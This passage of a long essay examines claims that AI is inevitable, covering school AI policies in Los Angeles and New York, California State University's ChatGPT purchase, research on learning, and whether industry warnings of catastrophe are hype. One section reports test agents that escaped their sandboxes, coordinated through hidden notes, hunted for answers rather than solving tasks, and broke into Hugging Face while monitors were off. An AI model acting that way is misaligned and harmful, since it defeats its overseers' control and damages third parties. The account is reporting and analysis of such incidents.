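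In Amodei's example, he would spend a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months, on safety. A quarter of a three-month lead would be about three weeks, which is long enough to run many tests on a finished model but far short of the year or two of research he now thinks is needed. To get that much time, the US would need a far longer lead or an agreement with China.

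## Schools and universities: the argument that AI is here to stay

A school district isn't racing a rival superpower, and if it declines to buy a chatbot this year it can still buy one next year. Yet people who sell AI to schools, and many who run them, also say that there is no real choice. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. AI is everywhere, and pupils already use it.
2. Pupils will need it at work, so schools have to prepare them.
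3. A school that refuses AI is therefore failing its pupils.

The first claim is largely true. Leon Furze's *The Myth of Inevitable AI* cites sources that put the share of students using AI at 60%, 86% and 92%. The second is also plausible, but a child who starts school in 2026, when ChatGPT is only four years old, won't look for a full-time job until about 2038.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, because a school has many choices between refusing AI and buying it for everyone. It can teach pupils about AI without giving them a chatbot. It can let sixteen-year-olds use one but not six-year-olds, or try a product in three classrooms before paying for three thousand. Schools also have good reasons to teach skills that machines already have, such as addition, which children still learn even though calculators are everywhere.

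### Widespread use and an obligation to adopt

Furze, who writes about AI in education, distinguishes ubiquity from inevitability. He quotes the American educator Marc Watkins, who calls generative AI "unavoidable, not inevitable". Teachers have to deal with essays that a chatbot may have written, whatever they think of chatbots. But this doesn't oblige them to accept a supplier's prediction of what their classrooms will look like in five years.

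Furze doesn't want schools to ignore AI, and thinks that resisting the technology itself is almost like resisting the internet, but he objects to treating its present form as fixed. He also doubts that pupils need lessons in using ChatGPT. He has never met an Australian school leaver who couldn't operate a smartphone, though he knows of no school that teaches this. His argument seems right for typing questions into a chatbot, but less convincing for noticing when a fluent answer is wrong, which many adults find hard.

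In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits treats the argument as the latest version of technological determinism and tests it field by field. He finds it most persuasive in national security, where falling behind could be dangerous. He thinks universities may have invested in AI before they had evidence, while it was already displacing the essay, one of the best tools teachers have for developing critical thinking. He asks what benefit would justify giving up writing.

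Eisikovits also relied on a July 2024 report that AI had almost no economic effect. That part of his argument soon became outdated, and a school that resisted AI because it didn't work would now have to reconsider. His question about writing has become more pressing, though, because teachers can learn less about a student from a take-home essay as models get better at writing.

His best precedent is the smartphone. For fifteen years people treated phones and social media as a fact of life, and then school districts across the United States began to ban phones. This is good evidence that a school can refuse something nearly everyone uses. But phones are easier to keep out than AI, because a teacher can see a phone on a desk, while an AI feature inside a reading program may look like any other part of the program.

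A debate piece from the University of Birmingham, *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), goes much further than Furze or Eisikovits. It calls AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". People can accept that AI is open to contestation without accepting that it is irredeemably harmful. If it were, no trial result could justify using it in a school, even for a disabled pupil who can't do the work without it. Eisikovits's advice to adopt AI piecemeal is more useful to a school board, which has to decide about particular products.

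### Los Angeles and a chatbot called Ed

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that by the following August the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was considering a more permissive policy. On March 20, 2024, he launched the district's own chatbot, Ed, at an event with balloons, a DJ and someone dressed as Ed's on-screen character, a sun.

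Carvalho said that Ed would analyse the district's records on each pupil, work out where the pupil was falling behind and suggest what to do next. He spoke of setting the pace for the nation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). At a conference in April, he promised that Ed would talk to pupils in 100 languages, "fall in love with you" and turn a system of 540,000 students into 540,000 "schools of one" (Keierleber, *Whistleblower*, 2024).

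Pupils got something more modest. Ed answered only the questions it recognised, and might respond to others with "Ask your teacher". Pupils who tried it at the launch got rather generic but potentially helpful answers. The supplier, a Boston company called AllHere, had until then mostly sold schools a text-messaging system that nudged families about absences. Experts told Education Week (2024) that the district didn't appear to have tightly defined the problem it wanted Ed to solve, and had chosen an inexperienced supplier and an overly ambitious timetable.

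On June 14, less than three months after the launch, AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district switched the chatbot off the same day. It had paid $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million over five years, and officials said they had not suspected any trouble. Pupils and parents could still find the same information through menus and links on the Ed website, so the district may not have needed a chatbot for much of what Ed did.

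Chris Whiteley, a senior software engineer whom AllHere had laid off in April, had meanwhile been warning the district and the state about pupils' data. He told Keierleber that nobody replied. He said the software attached personal information to every request it sent to the AI model, even when the question didn't call for it. When someone typed "Hello", for example, the chatbot brought up the pupil's grades and progress towards graduation. Whiteley also said the company unnecessarily shared pupils' information with other firms, and that servers abroad processed seven out of eight requests.

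The district replied that it had closely reviewed the platform for compliance with privacy law, and that its contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without written consent, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). One official said that the conduct Whiteley described would have broken the contract. If Whiteley is right, the clause didn't protect anyone, because the district hadn't noticed what AllHere was doing.

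Four days after the collapse, the district's board voted to build another AI-powered portal, this one for parents who want data on budgets and achievement, according to the education reporter Ben Chapman (2024). AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September. In November prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors, and she has pleaded not guilty, according to Education Week (2026). The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him with any crime when he left (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*).

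Ed failed because a company ran out of money, so it is poor evidence about whether a well-built AI tutor would help children learn, but much better evidence about how a public body buys a product based on promises. Stephen Aguilar, who studies AI and society at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that start-ups are under pressure to overpromise, but that the responsibility ultimately rests with the district. The district had some experience to draw on from its plan, announced in 2013, to give an iPad to each of its 650,000 students. That plan faltered after a slow rollout, with little use in classrooms and too little training for teachers.

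On September 2, 2026, the Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on district devices for one year for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Before that, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing a course on digital citizenship, according to Sunil's *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (2026). A committee will recommend new rules by the end of the school year. The decision surprised the school board, according to The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026), and parents who had come to a meeting to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches on the spot to say thank you. Ed's failure may have helped turn opinion, but those parents had also been campaigning against classroom screens in general.

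### New York's one-year ban

New York City, the largest district, had announced its own moratorium a few hours earlier. Its mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the technology industry of presenting AI for young children as both "inevitable" and necessary, according to the NYC Mayor's Office (*Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He replied that a technology doesn't belong everywhere just because it is everywhere. When he discussed preparing pupils for the future, he compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use.

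The policy follows the same logic. For the 2026–27 school year, it bars generative AI in school for nearly 600,000 pupils, from two-year-olds to eighth graders (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High school students take two 45-minute lessons a year about AI and its risks, and up to 50,000 of them can also try five approved programs under a teacher's supervision. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and the policy makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and students on career courses such as computer science. The city bars companion chatbots in every grade.

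The city also switched off the AI features in more than 38 programs that schools were already using. Schools must stop using any product whose supplier can't turn the AI off. Many of these features had reached pupils with little input from anyone close to them. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said at the announcement that he had received dozens of complaints the year before about children talking to an AI program to learn to read. He said the parents, teachers and principal all objected, while a small group in the education department was pushing it. In a case like that, AI seems inevitable to the school because someone higher up has already chosen it.

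Neither district has followed a straight path, as their main decisions since ChatGPT's release show:

| | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Bans ChatGPT | Blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks |
| Later in 2023 | Considers allowing more use | Chancellor says he is ready to "embrace" it |
| 2024 | Launches Ed in March, switches it off in June | |
| March 2026 | | Proposes letting teachers decide on most student use |
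| September 2026 | Blocks generative AI for all students for a year | Bans it through eighth grade for a year |

New York's March proposal lasted only a few months. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium and that the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft "missed the mark". Public pressure can therefore change a policy that officials have already announced, but it can also produce a policy in a hurry. Eight days before term, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), the city hadn't told the public which 38 programs it meant or how it would enforce the rules, and officials had admitted having little hard data on how much AI their schools used. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that the head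 of the teachers' union praised the accompanying limits on screen time but wanted the city to demand safeguards from suppliers instead of leaving schools to work out afterwards which products complied.

### California State University buys ChatGPT for everyone

In February 2025, California State University, the largest public four-year university system in the United States, announced that it would give a version of ChatGPT made for universities to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff on its 23 campuses. The 18-month contract cost about $17 million. The university wanted to prepare students for jobs that use AI, and to give all of them the same tools, whether or not they could afford a subscription. It also set up a board to advise on the skills employers want. The board's members included OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, which know a good deal about AI jobs but also sell AI.

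At that price the university paid about $32 per person, or less than $2 a month, compared with $20 a month for an individual subscription. The deal was a bargain if most students would otherwise have paid for ChatGPT themselves, but a worse one if many of them didn't want it or used it to avoid learning.

Some of the university's staff objected. Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, professors at San Francisco State, criticized the deal in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Their colleague Ronald Purser, a professor of management, argued in *Current Affairs* that the university was buying a tool that undermines learning while cutting the teaching students had come for. The deal came just after the governor had proposed cutting the system's state funding by $375 million, and one campus, Sonoma State, was closing departments. The $17 million would have covered less than 5% of that cut, so cancelling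 the contract wouldn't have saved the departments. The critics' stronger argument is that a university short of money should want more evidence before spending on something new.

Most of the students are adults who can decline to use the program, so the purchase is easier to defend than giving a seven-year-old an AI reading tutor. The university may still have been wrong to buy a licence for everyone at once, since it could have started with a few campuses and compared the results.

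### Do pupils learn more with AI?

Few studies can answer this question. A Stanford University review found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, of which only 52, about 3%, could test cause and effect, according to *Education Week*'s *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026). The review's earlier edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, had found 20 such studies among more than 800 papers in October 2025.

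Common problems in study design prevent most of the other papers from showing how AI affects learning. For example, if pupils who choose to use a chatbot get better marks, the chatbot may have helped, or keen pupils may be more likely to try one. One way to separate these explanations is to decide at random which pupils get the tool.

In the 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither type of use helped consistently. The earlier edition found that pupils often do better while they have the tool, but that this gain can shrink or disappear when they have to work without it.

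In an experiment at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students mathematics problems to practise. Some students had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers, and some had only their books and notes. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only books, and students with the hints did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the hint group did about as well as the book group. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have bought either product, but the exam results are a reason to avoid the ordinary chatbot and no strong reason to pay for the version with hints.

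Guilherme Lichand of Stanford presented a study in which middle school pupils did better on creative tasks with AI, then worse once researchers took it away, even though the tool had guardrails. Meyer reports this in *Highlights from Stanford's AI+Education Summit* and adds that "the triumphalism of 2023 is out" among attendees.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study, apart from industry-sponsored ones, showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils. This gap doesn't prove that AI harms them, and Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) points to some research in which personalised AI tutors improved learning. But a year's delay risks little, because pupils who wait still have a teacher and give up only a tool that may or may not help. Delaying RAND's early self-driving cars, by contrast, would have kept drivers on the road who were known to kill people.

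### What a ban can't reach

Keeping AI out of schools is hard now that companies build it into so many ordinary programs. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes banning it as technically "very difficult". Districts have even less control over AI use at home. In *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (Axios, 2025), many educators say that nothing can stop pupils from using ChatGPT on their own devices. OpenAI's rules bar children under 13 and require a parent's permission up to 18, but children can easily ignore them.

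Opponents of bans also worry that bans may widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils. A pupil with a laptop, a paid subscription and a parent who checks the answers can keep learning with AI at home, while a pupil whose only computer belongs to the school can't. This objection is serious if supervised use in school helps pupils learn. If it doesn't, the poorer pupil loses little and may even be better off than a classmate whose chatbot does the homework. The objection therefore depends on the same missing evidence as the case for the purchase. Where there is good evidence for a particular tool, the fairest response is probably to offer it in school with a teacher present. A district can do this without allowing every chatbot on its devices.

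A ban at school also leaves pupils to learn about AI on their own. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that schools have to teach when to use AI and when not to, because they can control its use only on campus. New York's two lessons a year are a start, but 90 minutes is little time to prepare pupils for a tool they may use every night.

Policy changes in Los Angeles and New York disprove the strong claim that schools have no choice about AI. Both districts allowed AI and then banned much of it, and Los Angeles switched Ed off in a day. But both had earlier banned ChatGPT and given up within months, so their current bans may not last either. Switching a product off also doesn't retrieve any records that a supplier has already sent elsewhere, or change how students use AI on their phones outside school.

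Both districts have to decide what to do when their moratoriums end in 2027. The coalition of New York parents, teachers and students that campaigned for a ban complains that the city has no measures for judging AI tools. The city could fix this fairly cheaply. It is already limiting its trial to five classes in each high school, so if more want to join, it could draw lots among them. At the end of the year it could give all the classes that applied the same test, without AI, and compare those that got places with those that didn't.

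## Warnings of catastrophe: are they also promotion?

The companies that build the most capable AI models promise great benefits, but some also warn that their products could help criminals break into computers everywhere, or even kill everyone. Critics think these warnings are effective promotion, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors, generals and hospital managers will pay for powerful technology.

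### What criti-hype means

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He thought many other critics spread companies' boasts by taking them at face value and merely calling the results terrible instead of wonderful. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that it is developing technology with an amazing power to make people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating its pitch.

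In 2026 people mostly apply the word to warnings from AI companies and their staff. The charge has three parts:

1. The warnings exaggerate what the products can do. Outsiders can check this, at least for abilities that already exist.
2. The warnings bring the companies money or influence. To show this, someone would have to compare companies that warn with similar ones that don't.
3. The warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

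A warning has to be exaggerated to count as criti-hype, so it isn't enough to show that a company profits from it.

### GPT-2, the model that was "too dangerous"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Headlines said the model was "too dangerous" to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

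OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Its review that month, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, reported that readers found the model's text convincing and that researchers had tuned the model to write extremist propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two other researchers had published their own copy of the full model in August, so waiting longer would have achieved little.

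The warning about GPT-2 was too pessimistic, but that doesn't make it insincere. OpenAI learned that the model was fairly harmless partly by releasing it gradually, which is why Brundage objected to Altman's hindsight. The publicity may also have helped OpenAI, which received $1 billion from Microsoft that July, though the model might have impressed Microsoft just as much without the warning. The delay did the public very little harm, but the false alarm probably did more, because people still cite GPT-2 as a reason to ignore later warnings.

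### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software. The company warned that "the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe", according to The Spectator Australia. The model could find and exploit critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including flaws that had survived decades of human review. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirmed that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computers than any model it had previously tested.

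Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It assessed the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them, meaning to use them in an attack. Epoch found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Outsiders could therefore confirm only part of what Anthropic had implied, but that part was worrying because many organisations take months to fix publicly known flaws.

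On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A cynic could say that Anthropic created scarcity in April and sold the product in June. Anthropic could answer that it waited until it had safeguards, though the White House's brief ban that month suggests the administration doubted them. Either way, Anthropic set its own standard for when the model was safe to release.

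The restriction may still have been useful if defenders used the delay to fix their software. Based on Epoch's estimate of how far open models lag in cybersecurity, they had about half a year before anyone could download a comparable model.

### The agents that reached Hugging Face

The next warning was about an actual incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) gave the company's account of how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

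OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran many copies as agents, each in a "sandbox", an isolated computer that was supposed to have no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these usually looked for the answers elsewhere instead of giving up. This behavior came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

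Since May, agents had been leaving one another notes in a shared service that the sandboxes used to install software, and they had found a way through it to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they used passwords left exposed online and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face and copy a limited amount of private data.

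Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation (Futrelle, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents took part. Some agents refused to join. The attack did not improve the others' scores. Many of them already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly assumed the grading program would also check how they had got it.

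OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated it, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though she didn't measure this. Some of OpenAI's findings are more reassuring. When the company later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

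The account has serious drawbacks as advertising. OpenAI admits that it missed early signs and hadn't switched on monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The description of a "swarm" that traded favours and debated ethics makes the models sound impressive. But someone who dislikes such language could say that OpenAI ran attack software without its usual safeguards and the software broke into another company. This plainer description makes OpenAI's responsibility clearer.

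### A resignation and the argument that followed

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) recounts that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

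More senior people had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests an "availability cascade" as one explanation. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread true or false claims, so the number of views is not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

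Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, called the risk "100 percent bullshit" on X. A week later, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He thinks the fantasy distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), in The Intercept, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from issues such as data centres and AI weapons. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, also objected, saying that Coxon was a junior employee who seemed to have joined Anthropic already intending to quit.

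Leigh Phillips (2026) answered Seymour's article a day later in Jacobin with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. He concedes that people have good reason to be suspicious after the hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after earlier predictions of doom, such as that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But he points out that the wolf does turn up in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Even when someone has a plausible motive to exaggerate, we still need to examine the evidence.

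In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, Philip Ball objects that reporters covering Coxon's claim assumed the people making the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and by a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. Ball went further in an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

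Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, which also depends on governments, armies and how people respond. Nobody has a track record at predicting it. Insiders are much more useful on narrower questions, such as what OpenAI's agents had written to one another. Only OpenAI and the investigators it let in could know that, and everyone else depends on such people to report it.

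Futrelle compares the summer's news to finding a cockroach, which usually means there are more. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its agents had got into four other companies' systems, and Meta reported one case. Google reported three cases in September, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *AI's existential crisis* that however likely extinction is, the public funds and fuels this technology, so while companies are warning about it, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

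### Do the warnings ask for rules or for trust?

A company that only wants to look powerful and responsible has no reason to ask for a law that would bind it. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes the story such a company would prefer, in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its creators can keep humanity safe from it. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident partly fits this story. The company lists stricter isolation, more monitoring and clearer rules on who can stop a test, and says the whole industry must pay attention, but it does not ask for a law.

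Other warnings did come with requests for rules. In July, after the agents' escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and Amodei has since outlined a law with audits and speed limits. Outside the industry, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI the day before Coxon resigned. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to UnHerd (2026). The bill is unlikely to be promotion, since it would ban the product.

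A company that asks for rules isn't necessarily acting in good faith either. Sacks suspects that AI companies want rules that would hold back newer competitors, and companies in other industries have done this. That suspicion is more plausible when the proposed rule is a licence that every start-up must buy, which favours incumbents, than when it is a duty that applies only to the largest developers, which falls mostly on the companies asking for it.

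How AI companies act when nothing compels them is also informative. Anthropic refused to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that it did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Because Anthropic can choose whether to allow each test, it is still asking to be trusted.

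Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies flood public debate with future risks for a similar purpose. If he is right, we would expect them to talk freely about extinction but resist rules about harm that people can already document. Comparing what each company says about superintelligence with how it lobbies on, say, chatbots for children would be a worthwhile test.

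In the EU, however, warnings about extinction did not keep regulators away, and they brought some of the people who gave them into the regulatory process. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated one such warning in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission made Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for such warnings, chair of a working group on its code of practice for AI, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind that idea.

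### People with nothing to sell

Worries about uncontrollable AI are older than today's AI companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that it is "demonstrably false" to call these worries a corporate PR stunt because they go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

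Phillips also names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the UK's AI Security Institute among those with no product to promote. Their statements are good evidence against the claim that the industry invented all the danger. But Bailey warned about risks to the banking system, so his warning doesn't support Hubinger's estimate.

Coxon himself gave up money by leaving Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have become his, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that a chief executive believes a warning. If sincere executives would issue it 80% of the time, and insincere ones 40% of the time because investors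 like it, hearing it should make that person only 67% sure. Now suppose that 5% of sincere employees would give up their shares to issue the same warning, but only 0.5% of insincere ones would. Someone who starts out 50% sure that such an employee is sincere should be 91% sure after hearing the warning.

Sincere people can still be wrong, even when they agree. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, and many people choose safety research because they already think AI is dangerous, so their similar estimates are much weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

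### What the companies gained and lost

It is easy to argue that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies raise money, but hard to prove it. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on five kinds of catastrophic risk from AI. Seventeen days later, as The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. It criticises Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, as too modest for someone who believes that civilisation may be in danger within a year or two.

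The modest remedies are better evidence than the timing. Investors usually negotiate a deal of that size for longer than seventeen days, and they could see what Anthropic's models did and how much customers paid for them. A warning might also frighten investors away, since it invites regulation and lawsuits. The New Republic, though critical of the industry, makes an inevitability claim of its own. It says that even if AI companies wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it", because employees would defect, investors would sue and China would continue.

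Companies have also accepted losses for the sake of caution. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts in February because the company wouldn't let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. OpenAI soon did business with the government in Anthropic's place. Refusing a use is different from issuing a warning, but a company that cared only about sales would presumably have agreed to the government's terms.

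SiliconANGLE reports that the investor Azeem Azhar proposed a test after Coxon resigned. If Anthropic is intellectually honest, he wrote, the risk should appear in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving a serious risk out of an S-1, so an omission would suggest that Anthropic doesn't consider the risk serious. Including it would prove less, because lawyers like to list every conceivable danger in these documents to make it harder for investors to complain later.

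### When disbelief lowers the standard

Criti-hype can lead directly to unsafe deployment. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's capabilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and has made users unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept wrong answers. A hospital manager who hears that AI may soon outwit humanity could easily assume that it can read a chest scan. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but it is plausible, so companies have a reason to specify exactly which abilities they are warning about.

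Treating every warning as marketing has a similar effect. If the claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability had been only a sales pitch, Anthropic would have had no reason to hold the model back, and the White House no reason to worry about its safeguards. President Trump already uses this reasoning when he talks of a hoax. Seymour and Lennard want more control over AI companies, but a politician who wants less can use their argument about doomsaying unchanged.

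In *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) thinks that much of the left has talked itself into hating, mocking and ignoring AI at once, and so has ceded to the right a debate about a serious threat. The charge is too broad, since Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and Futrelle and Phillips write for left-wing magazines. But it fits people who dismiss a safety test because they dislike the company that proposed it.

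Distant and present dangers may not compete for attention as much as critics fear. According to the polls Lichtenberg collects, opposition to data centres first became the majority view in the United States in February and March 2026, only weeks after Amodei's essay. The warnings evidently didn't stop people from caring about present problems such as their electricity bills. Some rules would also address both kinds of harm. A duty to report serious incidents quickly would cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts as well as agents that break into another company.

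Other critics take the warnings literally and turn them against the companies. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has often argued against AI hype, found it stunning that employees of an American company would publicly say they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes a similar objection in its title. On this approach, nobody has to decide whether the speakers are sincere, because they should stop if they are and have misled the public about a matter of life and death if they aren't.

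Even if Hubinger's 10% is ten times too high, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people still means 80 million expected deaths. But like Grace's argument about the stakes, this calculation assumes the danger is real, which needs separate evidence. Legislators can get some of that evidence without taking a position on extinction. They could ask OpenAI why its monitors weren't running during the tests that led to the break-in, and require any company that repeats such tests to keep its monitors on.

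## Effects on public opinion and oversight, and what critics propose

It is much easier to collect what people say to promote AI or warn about it than to find out whether they change anyone's mind. Rhetoric could help a company release an unsafe system if journalists repeat it, officials write it into policy, or the public stops asking for safety rules. Researchers have looked for each of these effects, and the evidence is best for the effect on the public.

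### News coverage

In 2018 companies largely set the agenda for British news about AI. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

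Newer coverage is warier, at least in North America. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI and pick out keywords. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American morals were more often about scepticism, risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress, prosperity or cooperation.

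North American outlets were negative in general, and somewhat less negative about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman compared the AI articles with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 41% of the North American comparison articles. In the other regions, only 13% to 15% of the AI articles were negative. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone.

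Neither study measured hype. Criti-hype gets into the news through stories with a cautionary moral, such as one about a model that could break into any bank, whose only source may be the company that built the model. To measure hype, researchers would have to check each claim against the evidence available when the article appeared, which is slow work. Piper and Pearman's sample of articles also ends well before the incidents and resignations of 2026.

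Readers in some countries see much less coverage of AI's dangers. An analysis of Chinese state-aligned media, described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found plenty of national pride and optimism but almost nothing about risk.

### Government strategies

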